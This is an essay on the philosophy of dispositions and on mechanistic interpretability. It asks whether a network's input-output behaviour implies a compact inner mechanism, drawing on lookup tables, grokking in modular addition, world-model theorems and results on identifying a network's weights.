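Experiments give some support to the premise about simple particles, because electrons and quarks behave like points with no internal structure. McKitrick tests the claim that their properties are dispositional by asking whether there could be negatively charged particles that were not disposed to repel one another. If there could not, then being negatively charged is itself a matter of being disposed to do such things. The premise about lower levels fits familiar cases, such as the molecules that make a glass fragile.

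Neil Williams (2009), in *The ungrounded argument is unfounded*, attacks the premise about lower levels. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his reply, the lack of parts shows only that a particle's dispositions do not rest on parts, and they could still rest on categorical properties of the particle itself. Physicists would not have come across these properties, because all they can do with particles is "poke and prod at them with bombardments, and see how they react". Anyone who studies a thing only by provoking it will describe it entirely in terms of its reactions, whatever other properties it has.

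Someone who can reach a language model only through a chat window is in the same position. They will end up with a list of dispositions whether or not the model has a simple mechanism inside, so the form of the list is not evidence for or against one. Similarly, in physics, the point about poking and prodding explains why physicists would miss a categorical ground if there were one, but by itself it gives no reason to believe there is one.

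Williams also argues that there are good metaphysical reasons for attributing categorical properties to particles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* describes several such reasons that categoricalists have offered. If charge consists only in how particles affect one another, there seem to be relations with nothing to stand in them. The equations of physics specify quantities, but presumably something has to have those quantities. A particle also has its mass when nothing is pushing or pulling it, and some philosophers find it odd that something actual should consist in what happens in merely possible circumstances.

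Armstrong also raised an objection about change, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quiddistically Different Worlds, Irremediable Ignorance, and Regress of Powers*. If every property is a potential to do something, then realising one potential only brings about another, and objects are "always re-packing their bags" without ever setting off. Bird restates this as a problem about identity. To say which disposition a thing has, one has to say what it brings about. On a purely dispositionalist view, that is a further disposition, which has to be identified in the same way, so the explanation either never ends or goes round in a circle. Bird answers that the pattern of connections can be enough to identify each disposition, just as a family tree can identify everyone without names if no two people have the same place in it. E. J. Lowe and others reject this answer. C. B. Martin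 and John Heil avoid choosing between dispositional and categorical properties by holding that every property is both, but they then have to explain how it can be both.

### Grounds known only by their effects

If Williams is right, a particle's charge may have a ground that no experiment could ever identify. David Lewis thought that this was our actual situation. Suppose physicists had a complete and true final theory. We could replace each property name in it, such as "mass", with "some property", leaving only the claim that there are properties with certain roles. If two of those properties exchanged roles, all observations would stay the same, so no observation could reveal which property has which role. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, takes the core of Lewis's thesis to be that our evidence can never rule out worlds that differ from ours only by such a swap.

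Rae Langton had found a similar thesis in Kant. She restricts it to "absolutely intrinsic" properties, which do not consist of causal, dispositional or structural ones. Without this restriction the thesis would be plainly false, since people know about some intrinsic properties, such as having a brain.

Many critics take this ignorance as a reason to reject the hidden properties. Bird says that the world with mass and charge swapped is just our world with the names exchanged. Sydney Shoemaker argued that if properties are independent of their effects, we could never know that two things have even one property in common. Lewis was not persuaded, because he saw no reason to assume that he could know everything, even in principle.

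Other critics accept that the hidden properties exist but deny that we are ignorant of them. Jonathan Schaffer and Langton herself have argued that we are ignorant of them only if knowledge requires an implausible infallibility. Leuenberger, in *Humility and constraints on O-language*, argues that Lewis relies on a highly implausible assumption about what our language can express. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* supports Lewis, arguing that his strict standard for identifying a property is at least one legitimate standard.

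Lewis believed that our ignorance of fundamental properties extends to the structural properties that depend on them, so in a demanding sense of "know" we do not know those either. In that sense, nobody knows what the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is, or even what a glass is. Lewis's thesis therefore gives no special reason to distrust inferred mechanisms in networks. Such a mechanism is an arrangement of activations and their effects, which is the kind of thing Langton allows that we can know.

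### Is a weight categorical?

Mumford's argument fails for a network at its first premise, because a network has parts. One could instead apply it to a single weight, which has no parts inside the network and only multiplies a signal there. In the four-weight network that computes absolute values, the weight of −1 turns an input of 3 into −3, and that describes the weight completely at that level. If weights are simple and purely dispositional, everything the network does might rest on bare dispositions.

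But a weight is also a stored number. A file might hold it as 16 binary digits, which are there even when no program is running and which an engineer can read without multiplying anything. In this respect the digits are like a shape. But the same digits could encode two letters of text, and they are a weight only because a program uses them to multiply a signal. Being a weight of −1 is therefore dispositional, and its ground is the stored digits together with the program and the machine that runs it. The digits depend on something physical, such as electric charges in memory cells. So a weight has the lower level that Mumford's particles lack, although that level is in the hardware, which researchers usually leave out when they describe the network.

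The electrons in those memory cells may have bare dispositions or Williams's hidden properties. It makes no difference to questions about the network which they have, since the same weights on a different kind of chip would give essentially the same outputs.

A network also allows a version of Lewis's swap. Suppose the two inner units of the four-weight network change places, along with their weights. The list of weights changes from 1, −1, 1, 1 to −1, 1, 1, 1, but the output for every input stays the same. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell which unit handled the positive inputs, but anyone who read the weights in the file could. Lewis's argument works for fundamental properties because there is no comparable record of them to inspect.

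McKitrick counts two properties as distinct only if having one does not entail having the other, which creates a complication if a network is thought of as a piece of mathematics. The weights 1, −1, 1, 1 in their layout entail, by arithmetic alone, that an input of −3 gives 3, so on her definition the abstract network's total ground is not distinct from its dispositions. This does not hold for the running machine, because charges on a chip lead to an output only given the laws of nature. In the abstract network, however, any sufficient basis would entail the output, whether it was four numbers long or four billion. The distinction between bare and grounded dispositions therefore does not help in finding a good explanation of a network, and the length of the basis matters more.

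### Why a compact ground does not follow

The determinism argument works better for a network than for a glass. McKitrick worried that events might follow one another without causes, but a computer produces each layer's values from the values before them. She also worried that the sufficient condition might lie outside the object. If someone copies the weights and architecture to another suitable machine, the copy behaves the same way, so what distinguishes this network from others lies inside it. Language models choose their words partly at random, but the weights fix the probabilities. We can therefore be certain, without inspecting the weights, that each of a network's dispositions has a ground.

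But the argument establishes only the total ground, and none of its steps limits how large that ground is. A sufficient condition remains sufficient when more is added to it, so showing that all the weights together suffice for a behaviour does not show that a small part of them does. Requiring the basis to be causally operative excludes weights that do nothing, but the basis could still consist of a billion weights that each do a little.

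A network that stores random answers satisfies every premise of the determinism argument and still has no compact ground for its behaviour as a whole. Suppose the inputs are the 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) strings of 20 ones and zeros, and someone tosses a coin to choose "yes" or "no" for each. The network can have one inner unit for each string whose answer is "yes". If the strings had only three digits, a, b and c, the unit for 101 would compute a − b + c − 1 and, like the units in the earlier networks, turn negative results into 0. It would give 1 for 101 and 0 for the other seven strings. A unit for any other string has a weight of 1 wherever the string has a one, a weight of −1 wherever it has a zero, and a suitable number to subtract. The output adds up all the units, so it is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

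With 20 digits, the network needs about half a million of these units. The rule for building them makes the description of the weights much shorter, but the description must still specify which strings get a "yes", and in nearly every case there is no short way to do that.

The proof is by counting. The answers can be written as a list of N binary digits, where N is 1,048,576, so there are 2<sup>N</sup> possible lists. There are fewer than 2<sup>N−20</sup> binary descriptions at least 21 digits shorter than the list, and each can specify at most one list. So fewer than one list in a million can be described in at least 21 fewer digits. For nearly all lists, then, no structure in the network could both produce all the answers and be short enough for a person to grasp.

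The network does have a compact ground for some narrower dispositions. For example, its disposition to answer "yes" to one particular string depends on one unit, with about 20 numbers. But tracing many separate answers to small structures does not show that the general ability has a compact ground. A different small structure could produce each answer, just as a different person could have written each letter in an archive.

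A "no" is harder to explain, even for a single string. The network outputs "no" because it lacks a unit for that string, so a basis that strictly guaranteed this output would have to cover every unit. Similarly, any circuit guarantees a behaviour only if nothing elsewhere in the network cancels its effect, which may depend on all the other weights. This is McKitrick's point about swamping again. A strictly sufficient basis would therefore often have to be the total ground. In practice, researchers can call a circuit the mechanism of a behaviour if it produces the behaviour while the rest of the network works normally, which is a looser standard than Prior and colleagues' definition.

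An argument from the total ground to a compact one needs a further premise about the behaviour or about how the network acquired it. One candidate is the conjecture that every sufficiently striking regularity has an explanation that someone could check. Determinism doesn't imply this conjecture, and the conjecture doesn't apply to a list of coin tosses, because such a list is not a striking regularity.

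### What a failed search shows

Mumford remarks that we can know that a thing is complex but not that it is simple, since a better experiment might find parts that earlier ones missed. Many nineteenth-century chemists thought that atoms were indivisible. Physicists later found electrons and a nucleus inside them, then protons and neutrons in the nucleus, and then quarks in those. The remark weakens Mumford's own argument, because the experiments on electrons show only that nobody has detected any parts.

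Researchers don't need to search for the parts of a network, but they do need to search for a compact ground, and that search has the same asymmetry. They can confirm a structure they find by intervening on it, but if they find nothing, there may be no such structure or they may have looked for the wrong thing. Gurnee and colleagues first trained their line-breaking probes on the wrong quantities. If they had stopped there, they would have missed the counting curve.

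Even an extensive search can rule out only the kinds of structure it tests for. Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads, and researchers delete them one at a time and find that a behaviour always survives. They have shown that the behaviour does not depend on any single head. It may still depend on two heads that can each produce it alone, so that it would stop only if both were deleted. Testing every pair would take 499,500 trials, and every group of three about 166 million.

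A failed search can be good evidence that no compact ground exists, if the search would probably have found one. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a behaviour has a compact ground. If the search method finds such grounds 80% of the time when they exist, a failure should lower the researcher's estimate to about 17%. If it finds them only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. Researchers could estimate the method's success rate by planting known mechanisms in networks and counting how many it finds, although designed mechanisms may be easier to find than those that come from training.

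In the coin-toss example, the evidence that the answers as a whole have no compact ground comes from knowing how somebody chose them, not from searching the network. A researcher who received the same network without its history could search it for years, find only half a million separate units, and still be unable to rule out a short rule behind the answers.

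## Inferring inner structure from what a model can do

Fluent conversation looks like better evidence of inner structure than reciting a memorised list of coin tosses, because a model that replies sensibly to almost anything would seem to need some organisation that many of its replies share. But the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that replies sensibly to everything without any such organisation. Any argument from a model's abilities to its inner structure therefore has to explain how the model differs from Block's machine.

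### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that stores every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. There are finitely many of these, because English has finitely many words, and a team of programmers picks them out. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the user's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

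Block was attacking the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He holds that the process behind the responses matters too. Someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once, and copies each one's moves against the other, will look like a genius until people learn the method. Block excludes only certain processes, such as looking up replies that someone else composed. He would count Martians as intelligent even if they processed information quite differently from humans.

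A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This argument requires the machine's replies to differ in some way from an intelligent person's, but Block designed the example so that no such difference would appear within the hour.

Whether or not the machine counts as intelligent, it shows that a finite set of correct responses, however large, does not logically imply any inner organisation beyond a list.

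### Counting the prompts

Block considers the objection that his machine is far too big to exist. He cites an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition. That reply doesn't help someone who wants to know how an actual model works, since that model has to fit on real computers.

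A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>94</sup>, different prompts of 20 tokens. A very large model has roughly 10<sup>12</sup> weights. At 16 bits per weight, it holds 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, which is too few to store even a yes-or-no answer for each prompt. The model must therefore compress, producing its outputs from something much shorter than a list of them.

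But a network with random weights also gives an output for each of the 10<sup>94</sup> prompts, so it compresses its useless behaviour just as much. And nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever send. The count is informative only when the model does well on prompts it could not have stored. Suppose a model can only look up stored replies to 10<sup>12</sup> sentences. If testers draw 100 sentences at random from Block's 10<sup>15</sup>, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the store, and the chance that all 100 are there is 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>. A model that replies well to all 100 is not relying on such a store. If the testers use published exam questions instead, the model may have stored every one.

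Even then, we can infer little from the count about the form of the structure inside. The weights already compress 10<sup>94</sup> entries into a trillion numbers. A compact ground has to be much shorter than the weights, and the count is no reason to expect one.

A model could also compress by using many unrelated tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords and returning stock responses. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" One such rule covers an enormous number of sentences. Block suggests that a relatively small set of stored conversations, combined with a bag of tricks like these, might converse as well as most people. A description of that machine could be much shorter than the full table and still be far too long and miscellaneous for anyone to understand.

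A compact mechanism may also lack the parts an investigator expects. Block imagines a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It avoids the explosion in size by applying the same few equations repeatedly, and it would talk about philosophy as well as the person does. But its parts correspond to particles, so an investigator looking for a part for each topic or belief would not find one. Only the computer's rules are compact, since it would also need an enormous list of starting positions.

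### Success on pairs that the network never saw

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue against the view that language models rely only on statistics about which words tend to follow which. One of their examples is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Researchers have studied grokking closely in networks that learn modular addition.

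Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37, because the hand passes 0 and keeps going. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on about 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to add almost all the others correctly as well.

The counting argument does not help here, because the whole table is small. Each answer takes 7 binary digits, so all 12,769 would fit into about 5,600 weights of 16 binary digits each, and networks trained on this task usually have many more weights than that. The network had room to store every answer, but its training data did not include the answers to the other 8,940 or so pairs. A network that memorised its training pairs and guessed the rest would be right about once in 113 guesses. If it also treated 50 + 100 as the same question as 100 + 50, it could answer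 the roughly 30% of unseen pairs whose reversed versions were in the training data, which is still far from nearly all of them.

So before anyone inspects the network, there is very strong evidence that it uses some general procedure that exploits the regularities in modular addition. This evidence depends on knowing how the network was trained. Someone who saw only the finished network's correct answers could not tell whether its developers had trained it on 30% of the pairs or all of them.

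The inference is also weaker than it may appear, because a general procedure need not be short. Beckmann and Queloz cite further evidence from DeMoss and colleagues (2024). While a network memorises its examples, measures of its internal complexity, such as the length of its shortest description, tend to rise. In networks that grok, these measures fall again just as the network starts to succeed on new examples, which suggests that a more compact procedure has replaced a longer one. Researchers have to examine the weights to measure complexity, so this evidence doesn't come from behaviour alone, but they can collect it without knowing what the new procedure is.

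### The clock and the pizza

When Nanda and colleagues inspected their network, they found that it used trigonometry, whereas a person would probably add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. Researchers call the network's procedure the clock algorithm, and a 12-hour clock shows how it works. The number 8 corresponds to a turn of 240° and 6 to 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full circle plus 60°, so the hand points to 2. The network computes the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the two separate angles, using formulas such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

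*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks with a similar design often use a different procedure, the pizza algorithm. It takes the point midway between the two numbers on the clock face. For 8 and 6, this midpoint lies towards 7 o'clock. For 3 and 11 it lies towards 1 o'clock, and for 1 and 1 it is at 1 o'clock itself. All three pairs add up to 2 on a clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 1, 7 and the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can compute the sum from the line the midpoint is on.

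The pizza procedure fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. For example, 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line, so it doesn't identify the sum. A network can get around this by using several clock faces with the numbers spaced differently, so that numbers opposite each other on one face are not opposite on another.

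Which procedure a network learns depends on details of its design. In the 2023 paper, the learned procedure switched sharply between the clock and the pizza as researchers varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. Some networks used more complicated procedures, and many ran several imperfect copies of the pizza in parallel. Success on unseen pairs was enough to predict correctly that all these networks had learned some general procedure, but it would have been wrong to predict that they all used the schoolbook method or all used the clock.

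*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two procedures are versions of a single procedure. It compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, 23 is the only number below 35 that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to an evenly spaced set of numbers, and only 23 is in both sets.

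The networks do an approximate version of this. In a pizza network that adds on a 59-hour clock, one cluster of neurons responds in a pattern that repeats about every 3.93 numbers (59 ÷ 15). A neuron in this cluster that responds strongly to a number therefore also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Other clusters have different spacings, and together the clusters single out one answer. The paper finds the same pattern in a clock network.

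This common account is more abstract than the clock and pizza accounts. It describes how clusters of neurons jointly pick out an answer, but it leaves out the step at which a network multiplies sines and cosines or takes a midpoint, so it doesn't show that distinguishing the clock from the pizza was a mistake. The networks share a procedure at one level of description and differ at another, and which features they would share couldn't be inferred from their success on unseen pairs.

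### Recovering a causal model from decisions

Modular addition is a single narrow task. Some researchers have tried to prove that broader abilities require a particular kind of knowledge, whatever the system's design. Their results concern agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue goals. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, and its regret is how far its performance falls short of the best possible.

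Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision to gain some payoff. A causal model of its environment is a graph of which variables affect which others, plus the probability of each variable's values given its causes. The agent has to decide well in the original environment and after a large range of changes to it. A change might fix a variable's value or shift it, and changes can be mixed at random. The agent knows which change has occurred, and an observer knows what the agent is trying to gain. The proofs also assume that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision doesn't affect the events that determine the payoff.

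Decisions can reveal a model. Every morning, without looking outside, a woman decides whether to take an umbrella. She cares equally about having it when it rains and not having it when it doesn't, so she takes it if the chance of rain is above 50%. A device makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. As somebody raises q from 0, she starts taking the umbrella at 0.2. The chance of rain at that point must be 50%, so if p is the natural chance, 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5 and p is 0.375. Her choices reveal this number even if she never stated it. They can also reveal causes. If forcing the sky to be cloudy moves the switching point, but pushing the needle of a barometer doesn't, then clouds affect rain and the needle does not.

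Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments that meet their conditions, optimal decisions under all these changes determine the whole causal model of the variables that affect the payoff. The exceptions require a delicate balance, as when a variable affects how much the payoff varies but not its average. If the agent's regret is small, the observer recovers an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. They also prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

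Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. If she can make good decisions there without trial and error, she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The conditions are demanding, because the doctor would have to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those she can't observe. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal only part of the causal model.

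### Recovering a world model from goals

In the next result, the environment stays the same and the goals vary. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, in which the agent always knows the current state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these transition probabilities never change. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of them.

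The agent accepts goals that are either sequences of up to n steps or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5, for example, it must succeed at least half as often as a perfect agent would. The agent is also assumed to choose its actions without randomness.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 30% of the time. Its goal is to push the door ten times and get the outcome it committed to at the start, either at most r openings or more than r. When r is 2, "more than 2" has a 62% chance, so a perfect robot chooses that. When r is 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance, so it switches. An observer who sees only the switch can work out that the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time. Longer series of pushes narrow the range.

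For an agent that meets the conditions, with n greater than 1, the error in the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. Take an event with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.5. If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.1, and at 10,001 steps it is at most 0.01. So an agent that often fails must still carry accurate information about its environment if it copes with long enough goals. The bound says much less about rare events. With 101 steps and δ = 0.5, an event with a probability of 0.001 could have an error of 0.006, so the agent might treat it as several times as likely as it is, or not allow for it at all.

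The paper also proves that nothing similar holds for an agent that pursues only immediate results. A robot that just has to open the door on its next push needs to know which kind of push works best, but not how often it works. An agent's policy for a single goal also reveals little about the environment. If the agent has one fixed action out of five in each of 20 states, it has 5<sup>20</sup> possible policies, so its policy carries at most about 46 bits of information, far too few to specify the environment's 2,000 transition probabilities.

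Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recovery procedure in a random environment of this size. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Later work weakens the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of bets. If one side of a bet has an 80% chance of winning and the other 20%, an agent with 3% regret on that bet chooses the wrong side at most 4% of the time. When the odds are even, the agent's choice reveals nothing, because either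 side gives zero regret.

Nayebi also separates the claim that an agent needs certain information from the claim that an observer can recover it. When the agent can't see the full state of its environment, different hidden processes may produce the same behaviour for every goal up to a given length, so an observer may be unable to recover the true transition probabilities. But the agent still needs a memory. For example, suppose two robots of the same make face the same closed door, and only one has seen somebody lock it. If each reliably makes the right bet about whether the door will open, something inside them must differ, since they now see the same thing. This shows that their inner states differ, but not what form those states take, and it covers only the differences that the goals test.

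### What it means to contain a model

A policy fixes what an agent would do in every situation for every goal, so it is a set of dispositions. The recovery procedure uses only the policy, so it would work even if the agent were a giant lookup table, like Block's machine, with an entry for each combination of state, goal and progress so far. If the entries were good enough, the table would "contain" a world model in the sense of the theorem, even though none of its entries was a probability.

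Richens and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the theorem proves the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. The conference proceedings version (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) is titled *General agents need world models*. "Need" is easier to defend than "contain" if it means the agent needs the information, in whatever form.

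They add that the agent's activations determine its policy, so the activations must encode a world model too. This is true in the same weak sense, because anyone who had the activations for every situation could work out the actions and then run the recovery procedure on them. It doesn't follow that some part of the activations represents a transition probability the way a position on the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a character count.

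The result is still more than a restatement of the agent's dispositions. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules of rationality acts as if maximising expected benefit according to some set of beliefs. Those beliefs could be completely wrong, and Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem, by contrast, shows how to recover the environment's actual probabilities. The recovery algorithm is the same for every environment, so the particular numbers can only have come from the agent. An agent that meets the conditions must therefore have acquired accurate information about its environment, either by learning it or because a programmer put it there.

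Other researchers use "world model" even more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term can refer to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict what will happen next, and that people can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. Someone who uses the term this broadly has not made a claim about the agent's internal organisation.

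The counting argument can narrow down that organisation a little, because an agent of limited size can't have a separate entry for every goal. How much it has to store depends on what the goals demand. In the environment with 20 states, there are about 10<sup>65</sup> goals of visiting 50 states in a given order, with no time limit. An agent could achieve all of them with a table of 400 entries, which gives the action to take for each pair of current and target states. Richens and colleagues prove, as a step towards their main theorem, that some such table always reaches its target eventually. The table reflects which moves are possible, but it doesn't contain their probabilities.

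Bets about how often something will happen require more. For a series of 50 attempts, an agent could store, for each of the 2,000 possible transitions, the value of r at which it should change sides. For a transition with a probability of 0.3, that value is 15. Dividing it by 50 gives the probability, so it would be reasonable to say that this agent has a world model. Another agent could store the correct side of each bet separately, with 51 entries per transition for the values of r from 0 to 50. No single entry in its table corresponds to a probability, although the point at which the entries change does. Both agents make the same choices on all these bets, so the recovery procedure would give the same result for both.

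## When input-output behaviour fixes the inner structure

An agent's bets don't reveal which kind of table it uses, but mathematicians have proved that for certain simple network designs, only one set of weights can produce a given input-output function, apart from trivial rearrangements. Anyone who knew such a function exactly could in principle work out the weights without inspecting the network.

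### Identifiability up to symmetry

Let θ be a network's weights and f<sub>θ</sub> the function from inputs to outputs that they compute. The weights would be identifiable from the function if f<sub>θ</sub> = f<sub>θ′</sub> implied θ = θ′. This almost never holds, because some changes to the weights, called symmetries, affect no output. Mathematicians therefore list the symmetries they consider harmless. The weights are identifiable up to those symmetries if all other weights that compute the same function differ only by changes on the list. In the same way, x² = 9 determines x up to sign, because x could be 3 or −3.

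Swapping the two inner units of the four-weight network is one such change. Another is doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight, which turns the weights 1, −1, 1, 1 into 2, −1, 0.5, 1. Neither change matters to an explanation of how the network works.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define identifiability through equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that an investigator cannot tell apart. These classes depend on what the investigator can do. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and an investigator can tell them apart only with a magnet. Joshi and colleagues add that identifiability concerns what an investigator can recover, not what exists. Even if a network's outputs do not determine some inner quantity, that quantity may still have a definite value in the network's file.

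### Sussmann's theorem

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, along a rising S-shaped curve, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A network with one input and one layer of n tanh units computes

f(x) = d + a<sub>1</sub> tanh(b<sub>1</sub>x + c<sub>1</sub>) + … + a<sub>n</sub> tanh(b<sub>n</sub>x + c<sub>n</sub>)

Each unit has an incoming weight b, a constant c that it adds (its bias) and an outgoing weight a. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that the function a network computes almost completely determines these numbers if no unit is redundant. Farrugia-Roberts (2023) sets out the conditions in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. No a or b may be 0, and no two units may have pairs (b, c) that are equal or negatives of each other. A network that meets these conditions is called irreducible. No smaller network of this kind computes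 the same function, and any other network of the same size that computes it differs only in the order of its units and in whether a, b and c are all negated in some of them.

To flip a unit's sign, one reverses all three of its numbers, which makes no difference because −a tanh(−bx − c) = a tanh(bx + c). There are n! ways to order n units and 2<sup>n</sup> ways to choose their signs. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, show that no two of these combinations give the same list of weights, so an irreducible network has exactly 2<sup>n</sup> n! equivalent lists, counting its own. With two units there are eight. Here are four of them for f(x) = 3 tanh(x + 2) + 5 tanh(4x − 1), with each unit written as (a, b, c):

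| First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | (5, 4, −1) |
| (−3, −1, −2) | (5, 4, −1) |
| (3, 1, 2) | (−5, −4, 1) |
| (−3, −1, −2) | (−5, −4, 1) |

The other four list the same units in the opposite order. A network with ten units has about 3.7 billion equivalents, but they all work in the same way.

Letting x be a complex number shows roughly why the outputs carry so much information. The function tanh then goes to infinity at evenly spaced points. For 3 tanh(x + 2), they are π apart on a vertical line through −2, and for 5 tanh(4x − 1), they are π/4 apart on a vertical line through 1/4. The spacing gives the size of the incoming weight, and the position of the line then gives the bias. Charles Fefferman used this idea in 1994 for tanh networks with many layers. According to *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020), he showed that under certain conditions the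 pattern of infinities encodes the architecture as well as the weights. The 2020 paper settles the question for tanh networks in general.

An observer needs the function's exact outputs only in a small region. Bioli and colleagues note that two irreducible networks whose outputs agree throughout any such region must agree everywhere, so the exact outputs for x between 0 and 0.001 would determine every weight. But nobody could measure those outputs precisely enough, because in that region a unit that computes tanh(x − 1000) differs from −1 by only about 10<sup>−868</sup>.

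Nearly equal outputs can also come from very different weights. The network 1000 tanh(x + 0.000001) − 1000 tanh(x) never gives an output above 0.001, so its outputs are nearly the same as those of a network that always outputs 0. But Bioli and colleagues prove that if the outputs of a series of networks get ever closer to those of an irreducible network with the same number of units, their weights also approach its weights, up to order and sign. The theorem does not give a figure for how close the outputs have to be for the weights to be close too.

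### Where uniqueness fails

If two units have the same incoming weight and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. For example, 3 tanh(x) + 2 tanh(x) is the same function as 1 tanh(x) + 4 tanh(x), and any other pair of outgoing weights that add up to 5 gives the same function too. Farrugia-Roberts proves that when a network has a redundant unit, all the weight settings that compute the same function are connected, so the weights could change gradually from any one setting to any other without ever changing the output. Randomly chosen weights would almost never produce a redundant unit, but training does not choose weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that it may favour networks with redundant units because they are simpler.

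The other small networks in earlier examples use units that turn negative values into 0, called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Reordering the units of a ReLU network doesn't change its function, and neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), nobody then knew in which cases these were the only changes to the weights and biases that preserve the function.

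Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a pair of networks that neither change can connect. Writing r(z) for the larger of z and 0, they compute

r(x + y − 2) + r(−x − 1) + r(−y − 1) − 6

r(2 − x − y) + r(x + 1) + r(y + 1) − 10

For x = 3 and y = 4, the units in the first network have activations of 5, 0 and 0, and those in the second have activations of 0, 4 and 5. Both networks output −1, and their outputs match for every other input too. Yet each unit in one network is active only when its counterpart in the other is inactive. A researcher who labelled units by the inputs that activate them would give corresponding units opposite labels.

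The two networks compute the same function because r(z) − r(−z) = z and the incoming weights of the three units add up to zero, so the leftover terms cancel. Most small changes to the weights would stop these terms from cancelling. Ramakrishnan proves that any ReLU network with one hidden layer is arbitrarily close to one that is equivalent only to networks obtained by reordering and rescaling its hidden units.

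For deeper networks, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, some settings of the weights are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling, and remain so after any small enough change. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, so the result does not mean that most settings of the weights are identifiable, or that training finds the ones that are. They also construct networks that have no redundant units but still have a continuous range of equivalents. So the absence of redundant units does not guarantee uniqueness for ReLU networks, whereas it does for the networks in Sussmann's theorem.

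These results compare networks with the same layout. An observer who doesn't know the layout faces a further problem, which Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, illustrate with the identity

r(1 − r(1 − x)) = r(x) − r(x − 1)

For every number x, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Both sides equal 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is larger than 1. The left side is a network with two hidden layers of one unit each, and the right side is a network with one hidden layer of two units. So the outputs of a ReLU network don't determine even how many layers it has.

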